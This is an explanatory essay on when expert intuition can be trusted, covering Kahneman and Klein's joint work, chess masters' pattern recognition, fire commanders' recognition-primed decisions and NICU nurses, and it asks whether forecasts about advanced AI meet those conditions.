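# When expert intuition can be trusted, and whether AI forecasting meets the conditions

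## Two accounts of expert intuition

Psychologists use "intuition" to mean a judgment that comes to mind quickly, without awareness of the cues that produced it. Experienced people depend on such judgments and often cannot explain them. A fire commander may feel that a burning house is about to collapse, and a stock picker may feel that a company's shares are about to rise. Both have years of practice and are sincere, and they may feel equally sure. The crew should act on the commander's intuition and leave the house, but the stock picker's clients should probably keep their money where it is.

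In *Don’t Blink! The Hazards of Confidence*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman (2011) describes a firm that gave him the results of some 25 investment advisers for eight consecutive years. If some advisers were more skilled than others, those who ranked high in one year should have tended to rank high in other years too. Kahneman correlated the rankings for each of the 28 pairs of years and found an average correlation of .01, about what chance would produce. This result shows only that no adviser was reliably better than the rest, which would also be true if they were all equally excellent. But Kahneman adds that at least two in three mutual funds do worse than the market in any given year, which makes that explanation unlikely. The advisers took the news calmly and gave more weight to their own experience of careful work than to a statistic.

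There is a plain reason to expect better intuition from a fire commander than from a stock picker. Kahneman and Klein (2009) point out in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that a building about to collapse very likely gives early signs, whereas any public sign that a share will rise would already have raised its price. Their agreement is notable because Klein had spent much of his career promoting expert intuition, while Kahneman had spent much of his demonstrating its errors.

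### Learned intuitions and shortcuts

Psychologists commonly distinguish automatic thinking (System 1) from deliberate thinking (System 2). Automatic thinking is involuntary and takes almost no effort, such as recognizing immediately that a friend on the phone is tired. Deliberate thinking, such as multiplying 17 by 24 mentally, requires attention. Intuitions come from automatic thinking. Checking them requires deliberate thinking, and people often don't do it.

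Intuition can be automatic and still be learned. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, use the example of driving. A learner has to remind herself to check the blind spot before changing lanes, but after thousands of hours of practice she does it without thinking. Skilled intuition develops in the same way, and it is accurate because it rests on patterns learned from experience. Herbert Simon, who studied chess masters, defined intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition," a definition that Kahneman and Klein both endorse.

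Other intuitions do not come from such learning. Suppose people are told that Julie, who is about to graduate, could read fluently at age four, and are asked to guess her grade average. Kahneman and Klein report that most people immediately think of a grade about as impressive as her early reading. Early reading is a weak guide to later grades, so the best guess is much closer to the average for all students. People judge how precocious Julie was, which is easy, and turn that judgment into a grade. This kind of shortcut is called a heuristic. Heuristics often work well, as Kahneman and Amos Tversky acknowledged in their early work, but they also lead to errors in a predictable direction, which psychologists call biases.

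Klein's school has mostly studied intuitions that grew out of long experience, while Kahneman's has mostly studied those that come from heuristics. That difference alone would partly explain why the two schools view intuition so differently.

### Fire stations and laboratories

Klein's school is called naturalistic decision making. Klein (2011), in *Insight*, recalls that in 1984 the US Army Research Institute asked for proposals on how people make life-and-death decisions under extreme time pressure. The usual method would have been to vary the time pressure on a well-understood laboratory task and measure the effect. But according to the literature Klein and his colleagues had seen, nobody should be able to make a good decision in less than half an hour, and people plainly did. So they asked firefighters about their hardest cases.

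Researchers in the naturalistic tradition still mainly study experienced people who have vague goals, high stakes and conditions that change as they act. Experts cannot reliably explain their decisions, so the researchers take them through particular incidents in a structured interview (cognitive task analysis) and infer from the details which cues they were using. They hope to teach those cues to beginners. The naturalistic school has a reputation for admiring experts, but a disaster helped to found it. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake, and the US Navy responded with a research programme on decisions under stress. The movement dates from a meeting in 1989, where 30 researchers compared what they knew about firefighters, naval officers, nuclear plant controllers and similar groups.

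The heuristics-and-biases school grew out of disappointing findings about professional judgment. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reported that simple statistical formulas nearly always predicted better than clinicians, and Kahneman, as a young army psychologist, found that his own confident assessments of officer candidates were close to worthless. In their first joint study, in 1969, he and Tversky asked methodologists and statisticians, two of whom had written statistics textbooks, realistic questions about sample size. The respondents knew how to calculate the number of subjects an experiment needs, but they chose badly when they relied on intuition. Tversky and Kahneman advised researchers to calculate sample sizes instead of choosing them by intuition.

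In *Conversations With Kahneman*, an essay written after Kahneman's death in 2024, Klein contrasts his own community's research on experienced people with experiments on "college students performing artificial tasks". This fairly describes what each side usually does, but there are exceptions on both sides. Kahneman's school has also tested people who wrote statistics textbooks, and researchers have found one of the best-known errors it has documented, the pull of an arbitrary starting number on a later estimate, in courtrooms and property sales. Klein's colleagues have tested his account of firefighters' decisions in the laboratory. The dispute depends less on where the research takes place than on what each side counts as good performance.

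### Two standards of performance

Naturalistic researchers compare professionals with the best of their peers. Firefighters have no scores like chess ratings, so the researchers ask colleagues. A captain counts as an expert when firefighters say that a blaze would not have spread so far had that captain been there. Heuristics-and-biases researchers compare professionals with the best possible use of the same information, in practice usually a statistical formula given the same facts. Kahneman and Klein acknowledge that this is a much higher standard, and a person can easily outperform every colleague and still do worse than the formula.

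*Deep learning-assisted diagnosis of benign and malignant parotid tumors based on ultrasound* compared radiologists with one another and with a neural network at judging from images whether tumours in a salivary gland were malignant. It measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen malignant tumour gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. Junior radiologists averaged 0.604, those of intermediate experience 0.740 and seniors 0.774. The seniors are experts compared with their colleagues, but the neural network, which was trained for the task, reached 0.947, and no radiologist surpassed it even after seeing its output.

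The comparison was somewhat unfair to the radiologists, who saw only still images and would normally watch the picture change as the probe moves. Experienced clinicians also don't always do worse than an algorithm. *A Systematic Review of the Clinical Impact of Implementing Artificial Intelligence*, which covers endoscopy of the throat and neighbouring passages, found 11 studies that broke down their results by the clinicians' experience. In most of them, the algorithm did about as well as the experienced clinicians. In one, the algorithm scored 0.926 and clinicians with more than 30 years of practice scored 0.927. An expert may therefore pass both tests, but the second has to be run to find out.

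The psychologist Robyn Dawes concluded that experts excel at knowing what to look for but are bad at combining what they find, which would explain how someone can be the best in the department and still make poor use of the evidence. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) cites a study in which expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw under a set of headings, and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings had practically no correlation with how long the patients lived, but the doctors' recorded observations did predict survival once a statistical model combined them. The comparison somewhat favors the model, because it was fitted to survival times while the doctors rated severity, but the result still fits Dawes's conclusion. Colleagues would notice an expert's skill at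 observation every day, but might never notice that the expert combines those observations badly.

Comparing experts with their peers fails when the whole profession lacks skill. Larrick and Feiler observe that an astrologer can reason consistently, even eloquently, about the stars and human behaviour without any of the predictions coming true. They therefore reserve the word "expertise" for knowledge that leads to superior performance the expert can repeat, since anyone may be lucky once. Comparing experts with a formula requires measurable outcomes and many similar cases, and fire commanders have few of either.

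### The joint paper of 2009

In *Adversarial Collaboration*, Kahneman complains that critics tend to caricature the opposing position, refute the weakest argument in the caricature and declare victory. He preferred to work with his opponents, so he asked Klein to help him find the boundary between the marvels of intuition and its flaws. They began in 2004, and the paper appeared in September 2009. Both remember the work taking longer than those dates allow, with Klein recalling about six years of active work and Kahneman six or seven. Members of both schools objected to the project. Klein recalls bringing what he thought was a nearly final draft to Kahneman's apartment after some years of work. Kahneman opened the door and said he was feeling mischievous, meaning that he wanted to make major changes.

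Kahneman and Klein agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to learn and the expert has had the chance to learn it through practice and good feedback. Kahneman pushed for their paper's subtitle, "A Failure to Disagree", which Klein later called "somewhat misleading" because they had disagreed all the time. Kahneman also later said that they "did not really agree".

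Kahneman and Klein said that their sharpest remaining differences were emotional. Kahneman was delighted when a smug expert failed, and Klein when a bureaucratic rule produced a stupid mistake. In a joint interview with McKinsey Quarterly, they also disagreed on practical questions. Kahneman was wary of intuition about any problem that is unique or nearly so, and said that Klein would trust it more. Klein thought that large business decisions, such as entering a new market, have enough structure for executives to listen to their intuitions, although he too wanted them to examine a gut feeling deliberately before acting on it. Kahneman thought checklists were most useful in unpredictable environments, because they restrain overconfidence. Klein thought they were best suited to predictable, repetitive work, because in a confusing situation it takes expertise to tell which item applies. He also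 feared that methods for preventing errors can get in the way of insights.

The two men agreed most about the clear cases, burning houses and share prices, and least about unusual problems that have some structure but that nobody has met often. Many questions about new technology look like problems of this second kind.

### Scoring a forecaster

Commanders and radiologists mostly give verdicts, but forecasters often give probabilities, which can be judged partly by their calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Larrick and Feiler cite meteorologists whose forecasts of a 90% chance of rain were followed by rain 90% of the time. In many other studies, people who say they are 90% sure are right about 70% of the time.

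Calibration alone is easy to achieve. In a town where it rains on half of all days, someone who forecasts a 50% chance of rain every morning will be perfectly calibrated. The forecasts will still be useless because they show no discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. The AUC figures for the radiologists measured only discrimination.

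The Brier score is sensitive to both. For each forecast, take the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) and square it; the score is the average of these squares. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and lower is better. Here are four forecasts of rain:

| Day | Stated probability | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
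| Monday | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Tuesday | 0.7 | 1 | 0.09 |
| Wednesday | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Thursday | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |

The squares add up to 0.50, and division by four gives a Brier score of 0.125. The person who says 50% every day gets 0.25. Now imagine a third forecaster who was certain of rain on the first three days and certain of a dry Thursday. He was right three times out of four, with squares of 0, 0, 1 and 0, and his score is also 0.25. One confident mistake has cost him his whole advantage over someone who knew nothing about the weather. (Four forecasts are far too few to judge anybody by; real comparisons need many more.)

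Researchers, executives and professional forecasters hold strong views about what advanced AI will do and when, and some of them seem to treat these views as something they can simply see, as the commander does with his judgment about the house. The Brier score cannot be calculated without outcomes, and without them both standards of performance amount to no more than reputation. Systems that nobody has built yet have no outcomes. But we can still ask whether anyone who reasons about advanced AI works in conditions where skilled intuition can form, and if so, on which questions.

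## Chess and pattern recognition

Much of what psychologists know about skilled intuition comes from chess. Players have ratings calculated from their results, so researchers can identify the experts without asking their colleagues. Kahneman and Klein trace the naturalistic school to early studies of chess masters.

### How masters find their moves

De Groot (1978), in *Thought and Choice in Chess*, describes experiments he ran as a psychology student in Amsterdam and first published in 1946. He gave players a position and asked them to think aloud while choosing a move, as if in their own tournament game. The strongest players were grandmasters and two world champions, Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe.

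De Groot found no large difference between stronger and weaker players in how many moves they considered or how deeply they analysed them. Even grandmasters seldom looked at more than 100 continuations. The players differed in which moves they considered. Masters thought of good moves almost immediately, while weaker players spent a lot of time analysing bad ones and often never considered the best move. In de Groot's judgment, Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

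De Groot also tested what players could take in at a glance. He showed them, for about five seconds, a position from a game they did not know and asked them to rebuild it from memory. Grandmasters and masters typically put 23 or 24 of 25 pieces on the right squares. Performance fell sharply below master level.

### The recall experiment of 1973

This might only mean that people with excellent memories become good at chess. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, tested that possibility with three players: a master, a strong amateur (rated "Class A" in the American system) and a beginner. They took positions from the middle game (24 to 26 pieces) and endgame (12 to 15 pieces) of published games. They also made scrambled positions by putting the pieces from real games on random squares. Each player saw a position for five seconds and then rebuilt it on an empty board, taking as long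 as he liked.

On real middle-game positions, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four. In endgames, which have less structure, the scores were about eight, seven and four. On the scrambled boards, playing strength made no difference, and all three players did worse than the beginner did on real positions.

If the master simply had a better memory, he should have remembered the scrambled boards better too, because the pieces, the board and the five seconds were the same. Scrambling removed only the arrangements he knew from other games. *Chess as a Behavioral Model* (2013) cites a literature review by Hearst and Knott, which found that masters' general memory is no better than average, even among those who can play many games at once blindfolded.

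The master scored lower than de Groot's masters had, and Chase and Simon suspected that the positions they had chosen were the reason. Some came from games between weaker players, and some were taken from the middle of an exchange of pieces. The master complained that certain positions looked "unreasonable". When Chase and Simon switched to positions from master games that were not in mid-exchange, his score rose from 62% to 81%. So even among real positions, he best remembered those similar to what he was used to.

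Some of his score probably came from guesswork. A player who knows where pieces usually stand can fill in gaps, and de Groot calculated that setting up the typical position from master games would put more than 44% of the pieces on the right squares. Chase and Simon saw their master reasoning about where pieces ought to be towards the end of his attempts. But guessing well also takes experience of real games, so it doesn't support the idea that masters have better memories in general.

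### Chunks

Chase and Simon explained the master's advantage by "chunks", groups of pieces that a player recognizes at once and handles as a single unit. People can hold only a few units in short-term memory, so a player can remember more pieces when each unit contains several. Similarly, someone who reads English can glance at a short sentence and repeat it, but could not do that with the same letters in random order.

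Chase and Simon located the boundaries between chunks by filming the players as they copied a position that remained in view. The pieces a player put down after a single glance usually followed each other within two seconds, so Chase and Simon treated any longer pause as a boundary. They then checked whether the pieces within a chunk were related in chess terms. Pieces that a player placed in quick succession tended to defend each other, stand side by side or share a colour, while pieces separated by a long pause had such relations little more often than chance would produce. More than three quarters of the master's chunks were of three familiar kinds: chains of pawns, a king sheltered in its usual corner, and clusters of pieces of the same colour.

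Chase and Simon found that the master recalled more chunks than the other players in middle-game positions, nearly eight against five or six. They had expected him to remember the same number of chunks, only larger ones. His chunks were somewhat larger, averaging 2.5 pieces against 2.1 for the amateur and 1.9 for the beginner.

### Counting the patterns

Researchers often say that chess masters know 50,000 patterns, and Kahneman and Klein give a range of 50,000 to 100,000. Nobody has counted them directly. Simon and Gilmartin wrote a computer program that stored chess patterns and used them to rebuild positions, and it matched the percentage of pieces that a Class A player recalled. Extrapolating from these simulations, they estimated that a master would need between 10,000 and 100,000 patterns.

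The range is wide because a small error in measuring a master's recall would become a large error in the estimated number of patterns. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of Random and Distorted Chess Positions*, ran a later program of the same family and found that its recall rose with the logarithm of the number of patterns it had stored, so each doubling of the store added roughly the same amount to its score. They treat 50,000 as an order-of-magnitude estimate, comparable to the number of words a college-educated person knows.

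The psychologist Dennis Holding thought even this estimate was far too high. He argued that 2,500 patterns might be enough if players store only the relations between pieces and not the squares they stand on, because one pattern could then serve for both colours and for many parts of the board. Gobet and Simon tested his idea by mirroring positions left to right, which preserves every attack and defence and so should not affect recall if Holding was right. Their program, which stored patterns together with their squares, recalled 65% of the pieces in normal positions and 53% in mirrored ones. Human players also did worse on mirrored positions. They therefore seem to learn many patterns on particular squares, which favours the larger estimate, although Gobet and Simon allow that players may also store some patterns in the more general form.

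### Templates, and a small advantage on scrambled boards

The 1973 experiment had obvious weaknesses, and Simon himself later helped to correct them. Gobet and Simon (1998), in *Expert Chess Memory*, point out that it included only one master, who was not playing much at the time, and that the number of pieces he could pick up in one hand may have limited the apparent size of his chunks. They repeated it with 26 players, who placed pieces one at a time on a computer screen:

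| Group | Players | Pieces recalled, real positions | Pieces recalled, scrambled positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masters | 5 | 92% | 19% |
| Experts | 9 | 57% | 14% |
| Class A players | 12 | 32% | 12% |

The two-second boundary held up, but the masters' chunks were much larger than the 1973 master's. Other findings had already conflicted with the original theory. If players keep a position in short-term memory, giving them another task before they rebuild it should make them forget much of it, but *Five Seconds or Sixty?* cites several experiments in which they forgot little. Chess masters can also remember several boards shown one after another. One master practised until he could reproduce as many as nine, with up to 160 pieces correctly placed, far more than short-term memory could hold.

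Gobet and Simon therefore proposed that the chunks a master sees most often grow into larger structures called templates. A template has a fixed core, such as the usual arrangement after a certain opening, and slots for the details that vary from game to game. Building a template takes long study, but a master can fill its slots within seconds, so the details of a new position go almost straight into long-term memory. Templates also link to plans and typical moves. This would explain why masters often describe a position by its opening or its main strategic plan and almost never list clusters of pieces.

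The table also shows masters slightly ahead on scrambled boards. That difference could have been chance, but *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) collected 13 comparisons from different experiments and found the strongest group ahead of the weakest in 12. If skill made no difference, a result that lopsided would occur only about once in 600 times. The exception was the 1973 experiment that had made the original finding famous. The advantage on scrambled boards is small. An extra 400 points on the Elo scale, the standard chess rating, comes with about one more piece recalled, compared with about five more on a real board.

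Gobet and Simon think stronger players recall more of a random board because it sometimes contains familiar patterns by chance, and players who know more patterns notice more of them. Their program's recall of scrambled boards also improved as it learned more patterns from real games. They considered it less likely that stronger players were just guessing more, and in their data masters put fewer pieces on wrong squares than the other groups did. Textbooks that said experts lose their whole advantage on random material were slightly wrong, but the advantage that remains fits the idea of stored patterns quite well.

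### Recognition and calculation

Simon's definition of intuition as recognition came out of this work. A familiar arrangement on the board is a cue that gives the player access to what she has stored with it, often including a promising move. She is aware of the move but not of the memory search that produced it, so she says she simply "sees" it. Chase and Simon thought this description was accurate, because years of practice had turned slow, conscious reasoning into fast perception.

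The recall experiments measured memory, and a player can remember a position perfectly and still choose a bad move. Holding objected that most of the patterns in the 1973 experiment consisted of pawns, which suggest few moves, and that the patterns were too small to be very useful. Gobet and Simon replied that players learn a lot from pawn structures, including where to put their other pieces. They conceded that the objection about size might have some merit, which was partly why they thought the larger templates mattered.

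Holding also argued that chess skill depends heavily on calculation, which means thinking through moves and replies. He and Reynolds showed partly random positions to players rated from 1000 to 2200. The stronger players remembered these positions no better than the weaker players but found better moves in them. Campitelli and Gobet later gave players complex positions to solve and found that the stronger ones looked further ahead, searched faster and examined more possibilities. Their result differs from de Groot's, possibly in part because of the difficulty of the positions. Players have little reason to calculate deeply when a good move is easy to find.

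Those who think chess skill is mainly pattern recognition point to fast chess. Masters can play high-quality games with only five minutes for all their moves. Studies of speed chess, including one by Klein and colleagues, and of exhibitions in which a grandmaster plays several opponents at once, suggest that severe time limits do not harm experts' play very much. If skill consisted mainly of calculation, such limits should harm it greatly. Extra thinking time may still help, since these studies suggest only that the harm is limited.

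According to Gobet and Simon, players also use recognition when they calculate. When a player imagines a move, she recognizes patterns in the resulting position, which suggest further moves, and the process repeats. This would make Holding and Reynolds's result compatible with their theory, because a position with nothing familiar in it may lead to familiar ones a few moves later. The explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, since its supporters can attribute good calculation to recognition as well.

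The evidence suggests that chess masters rely on both recognition and calculation. Recognition gives them a few good candidate moves and a quick sense of which side is better, and calculation checks these. De Groot's players worked roughly this way. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's summary of his phases, they first got a general grasp of the position, then tried out sample lines, then analysed one or two candidates in depth, and finally went back over their reasoning. Klein later found that firefighters also acted on recognition and a quick mental check. Without the check, even a very strong player may miss a better move because a familiar one came to mind first.

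### Why chess suits intuition so well

Chess is unusually well suited to developing this kind of intuition. The rules never change, so a pattern that was dangerous last year is dangerous today. Both players see the whole board, and neither hidden information nor chance can make a good move fail. At each turn a player chooses from a limited set of distinct moves. A game usually ends within hours in a win, a loss or a draw, and a computer can then show the player which moves were mistakes.

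Players can also repeat the experience thousands of times and study other people's games as well as their own. Simon and Chase estimated that reaching a high level takes about 10,000 hours of practice and study, or roughly ten years. This practice helps because the same patterns recur. When Chase and Simon put the same pieces on random squares, their master's advantage disappeared.

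## How firefighters, soldiers and nurses decide

Unlike a chess player, a fire commander sees only part of the scene, and the fire spreads while he thinks. Klein and his colleagues doubted that anyone could weigh a long list of options under such conditions. They expected commanders to compare only two, which they considered a radical hypothesis.

### The fireground interviews

For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 fire officers, who averaged 23 years' experience, about 32 unusual incidents. Each officer first told his story without interruption. The interviewer then put the events on a timeline and went back over them, asking what the officer had known at each moment, what he was trying to achieve, what else he had considered and what mistake a less experienced officer might have made. Klein later named this form of cognitive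 task analysis the critical decision method.

The researchers identified 156 decision points, moments when the officer could have done something else. By the officers' estimates, most decisions took less than a minute. Officers compared options at fewer than 12% of these points, and at more than 80% they recognized a familiar kind of situation and did what usually works in it. The hypothesis did not go far enough, because officers usually considered only one option and did not feel that they were making decisions at all. Sometimes the interviewers had to suggest the alternatives, including some that only a novice would try. Much of the comparing took place at one fire, at an oil pumping station, that was unlike anything the local crews had fought before.

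The researchers had also expected officers to reason from particular fires they remembered, but they found only three examples. In one, an officer moved a crowd back because he remembered a billboard falling off another burning building. The officers had seen hundreds of fires, and individual fires seemed to have merged into general types in their memory, somewhat as a chess master's games merge into patterns.

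### The recognition-primed decision model

Klein called this way of deciding "recognition-primed" because recognition suggests an action but the commander can still reject it. *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993) describes the steps. The commander notices some cues and recognizes the situation as typical of a kind he knows. He then knows which other cues matter, what is likely to happen next, which goals are realistic and what people usually do. If there is time, he imagines carrying out the usual action there, which Klein calls mental simulation. If he foresees no problem, he does it. If he foresees one, he tries to fix the plan, and if he can't, he rejects it and considers the next most typical action. He is looking for the first option that will work, not necessarily the best one. If events contradict his expectations, he has probably misunderstood the situation.

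For example, in December 1981 a fire captain answered a call about a fire in the basement of a four-storey apartment building. He saw no smoke from the front, but in the basement he found flames climbing the laundry chute. From these cues he recognized a vertical shaft fire, which crews fight from above. He had arrived quickly and seen no smoke, so he expected the fire to be in its early stages. His goal was to put it out, and the obvious action was to send a hose to the second floor.

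His crews soon reported that the fire had already passed the second floor, which contradicted his expectation. When he returned to the front of the building, he saw signs of fire at the top. He pictured how the fire must have climbed the chute, hit the ceiling of the fourth floor and spread along the corridor towards him. He now recognized that the whole building was in danger. His goal changed to getting people out, and the front staircase, which had hardly mattered before, became the escape route he had to protect. He called for more crews and began the evacuation. He changed his plan because he now understood the fire differently, and he never weighed fighting it against evacuating the building.

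Sometimes a commander notices only that something doesn't fit. In one case, a captain was spraying water on flames in a house, but the room stayed unusually hot and was strangely quiet. He ordered his men out, and soon afterwards a floor collapsed. He had not suspected that the main fire was in the basement. He credited a "sixth sense", but Klein and colleagues thought he had reacted to a mismatch, because in his experience a fire that hot would be louder and would cool when he sprayed it.

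The captain at the apartment building used his imagination mainly to work out what had happened, but a lieutenant at a highway overpass used his to test what to do. A semi-conscious woman was lying face down across the metal supports of a road sign, and two of his crew were holding on to her. The standard rescue harness fastens from the front, so he imagined turning her over and saw that this would endanger both her and his men. Fastening the harness from behind would strain her back, so he rejected it. He rejected a second standard device, a strap, for the same reasons, and could not think of another way to use it that was simple enough to explain to his crew. Then he thought of the belt that firefighters use to attach themselves to ladders, which has one buckle and can go on from behind. He called for the belt less than a minute after arriving.

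The belt was designed to fit over a firefighter's thick coat, and the woman slipped through it. Luckily, a crew on a ladder below caught her. The lieutenant realized only afterwards that he could have tied a rope around her wrists. Testing options one at a time is fast, but a commander may stop at one that merely seems adequate, and he can't choose one that never occurs to him.

### Evidence from soldiers

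Klein and colleagues compared the fire commanders with several other groups, including soldiers:

| Group | Decisions | Share made by recognition |
|---|---|---|
| City fire commanders, original study | 156 | 80% |
| Expert fire commanders, later study | 48 | 58% |
| Novice fire commanders, later study | 33 | 46% |
| Wildfire commanders | 110 | 51% |
| Tank platoon leaders | 55 | 42% |
| Design engineers | 51 | 60% |

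The military figure is the lowest in the table, but the tank platoon leaders were cadets in their first ten days of training, so the figure is weak evidence of how experienced soldiers decide. It fits Klein's view that beginners compare options more often because they have fewer patterns to recognize. The difference between expert and novice fire commanders fits that view too, but the two groups made only 81 decisions in total, so the gap of 12 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

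Klein concluded that people rely on recognition more often than on comparison, even for difficult decisions. The table supports this less strongly than the 80% figure suggests, because that figure includes trivial decisions. The later study of fire commanders counted only non-routine decisions, and the share dropped to 58% even among experts. The wildfire commanders used recognition for 56% of their decisions about fighting the fire but only 39% of those about organization, such as whether to relieve someone of command. However, the table may understate reliance on recognition, because the coders counted a decision as analytical if they found any sign that the person had contrasted two options, even briefly. Kahneman and Klein report that researchers have since found the same way of deciding in military command and in the management of offshore oil installations.

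### Nurses and infected infants

Nurses in neonatal intensive care can sometimes tell that a baby is developing a life-threatening infection before the blood test comes back positive. Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter, two of Klein's colleagues, tried to find out how. They interviewed 22 experienced nurses, who at first could not explain their judgments. But by asking about particular babies, the researchers drew out a range of cues. Some of these had not appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Crandall and another colleague then confirmed the findings with nurses at a different hospital and developed a training programme for new nurses.

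Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, used the same method to study necrotizing enterocolitis, a disease in which infection destroys part of the bowel. The early signs include a slightly larger belly, food left in the stomach and traces of blood in the stool. Most babies in intensive care are likely to show such signs at some point, and each sign usually has a harmless explanation. When experienced nurses saw one or two of them, they checked the baby's chart and watched for signs of infection elsewhere, such as a change in colour or activity, or more frequent pauses in breathing. If these appeared too, the nurses usually called a doctor or the nurse in charge. A hard or discoloured belly meant the baby needed help immediately. Textbooks often listed all these signs without separating the early ones from the late ones.

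Militello was surprised to find few differences between 14 nurses whose managers had named them as experts and five who had worked in intensive care for one to three years. She suggested that two years of nursing might be enough to learn the necessary strategies. Alternatively, the interviews may have brought out what most working nurses know but not what makes the best ones better.

The confirmation at a second hospital suggests that the cues in the original study were not peculiar to one group of nurses. It doesn't show how often nurses who rely on those cues are right, or how many healthy babies they would suspect of being ill. According to a grant summary on Grantome, a database of research funding, the researchers planned to have experienced and novice nurses evaluate the profiles drawn from the interviews, which would again test the findings against nurses' opinions. In a stronger test,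 nurses would record their suspicions before the blood results arrived, and researchers would then count the hits, misses and false alarms.

### Criticism of the interviews

All of these studies depend on memory. Most of the fires had happened within a year of the interview, but the floor collapse had happened ten years earlier. Klein and colleagues also describe the laundry-chute fire inconsistently. In their analysis, the captain saw smoke coming from under the eaves, but in their summary of the interview, he saw flames on the fourth-floor landing. The mistake may be theirs and not his, and it hardly changes the story, but it concerns the cue that changed his mind, which these interviews are supposed to recover.

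In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often cannot report accurately on their own mental processes. Klein and his colleagues replied that they had asked officers what they saw, heard and thought, and did not simply ask why they acted. The officers firmly denied having considered other options even when the interviewers suggested some, so they were probably not just saying what the researchers wanted to hear. The researchers had also chosen difficult incidents, in which officers would be expected to deliberate more than usual.

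These are reasonable replies, but an officer might sincerely deny a comparison he had made too quickly to notice. Klein answered that anyone who believes in such hidden comparisons has to prove they exist, and that people are unlikely to do a formal analysis in less than a minute. He is probably right about formal analysis, but an officer could form a rough preference between two actions much faster than that, and interviews can't rule it out.

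The coding also required judgment, because the researchers often had to infer what the alternatives had been. In the original study, they did not formally check whether different coders would agree, but a later test of their coding methods found 87% to 94% agreement. This makes the percentages more trustworthy as descriptions of what people said in interviews.

The lack of scored outcomes is a bigger problem. Klein and his colleagues said they were studying how officers decided, not whether they decided correctly. They chose officers with high rank and long experience, and Militello relied on managers to say which nurses were experts. To judge the captain's "sixth sense", we would need to know how often he had pulled his crew out of a house that stayed standing, and how often he had missed a real danger. People are more likely to remember and retell the times a strange feeling saved them.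 Militello did ask nurses about babies they had wrongly suspected and cases they had missed, but a few examples of each do not give an error rate.

Klein and his colleagues presented their interviews as a way to generate hypotheses for others to test, not as proof of the model. Kahneman and Klein cite two laboratory tests. In 1995, Klein and three colleagues asked chess players to think aloud about unfamiliar positions and found that the first move the players considered was usually good. In 2003, Joseph Johnson and Markus Raab showed handball players video scenes and asked what the player with the ball should do. The options that came to mind first tended to be better than those that came later. Both experiments support the claim that experienced people can think of a good option without first generating a long list. Neither experiment tested whether fire commanders and nurses have equally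 good first ideas.

### The USS Vincennes

Experienced people can also mistake one situation for another. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes, a cruiser that was one of the US Navy's most technologically advanced ships, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter jet coming to attack them. The captain ordered his crew to fire, and all 290 people on the plane died. The mistake helped to found the naturalistic school. The Navy's investigators found that the ship's data had shown the plane climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending. They suggested that the crew had expected an attack and had unconsciously distorted the information to fit. In Klein's model, a commander can tell that he has misunderstood a situation when events contradict his expectations, but not if people misread the evidence of the contradiction.

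Naturalistic researchers have studied the incident in detail. Klein himself warned that recognition is a poor way to anticipate an enemy, because a commander who must prepare for the worst case may fall into "tunnel vision and self-deception".

Klein was more forgiving about a similar disaster in 1973, when Israeli forces brought down a Libyan airliner that had strayed over Sinai, killing more than 100 people. The plane had seemed about to land and had then turned away. An Israeli general tried and failed to think of a reason an innocent pilot would do that, and concluded that the flight was not legitimate. Klein wrote that it was hard, even in retrospect, to name a better strategy. But the general's failure to think of an innocent explanation was weak evidence that there wasn't one, and the crew had in fact lost their way.

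## The conditions under which intuition becomes skilled

The interviews with fire officers and nurses show how experienced people decide, but not how often they are right. Kahneman and Klein wanted to judge an expert's intuition even without a record of its accuracy, so they looked at the kind of work the expert does. They started from Simon's definition of intuition as recognition. People can recognize a situation only if it contains meaningful signs and they have had a chance to learn what those signs mean.

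### Valid cues and a chance to learn them

The first condition is a high-validity environment, which Kahneman and Klein define as one where objectively identifiable cues have a stable relationship with later events or with the results of possible actions. The cues must be identifiable in principle, but the expert doesn't have to know which ones she is using. A small child can't explain how he tells a dog from a cat, and the nurses at first couldn't explain how they knew that a baby was ill.

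The second condition is an adequate opportunity to learn those cues, which means prolonged practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". The amount of practice needed depends on the task. A child can learn to recognize dogs without seeing thousands of them. Chess takes far longer to master, although Larrick and Feiler note that some players have become grandmasters after only 3,000 hours. They also point out that people stop improving when practice no longer challenges them, so a doctor could see simple cases for 10,000 hours and still be poor at difficult ones. Kahneman and Klein acknowledge that talent matters too.

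Either condition can hold without the other. A stock trader gets plenty of practice and soon learns whether a share has risen, but if public information can't predict the price, he can't learn to predict it through practice. When a skyscraper burns after unexpected damage to the heat shielding on its supports, the fire obeys the same physics as any other and may well give warning signs, but a commander who has never faced such a fire has had no chance to learn them. Kahneman and Klein would attribute a correct intuition in either case to luck.

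An environment can have high validity and still be uncertain. Kahneman and Klein count poker as a high-validity game, although good players lose many hands. Suppose a player can recognize when an even-money bet will win 60% of the time. She will still lose two of every five such bets on average, and on a bad evening she may do worse than a weaker player. But the odds are the same the next evening, so over thousands of hands she will make money. She also needs many hands to learn which situations are favourable, because she can't tell from one result whether a bet was good.

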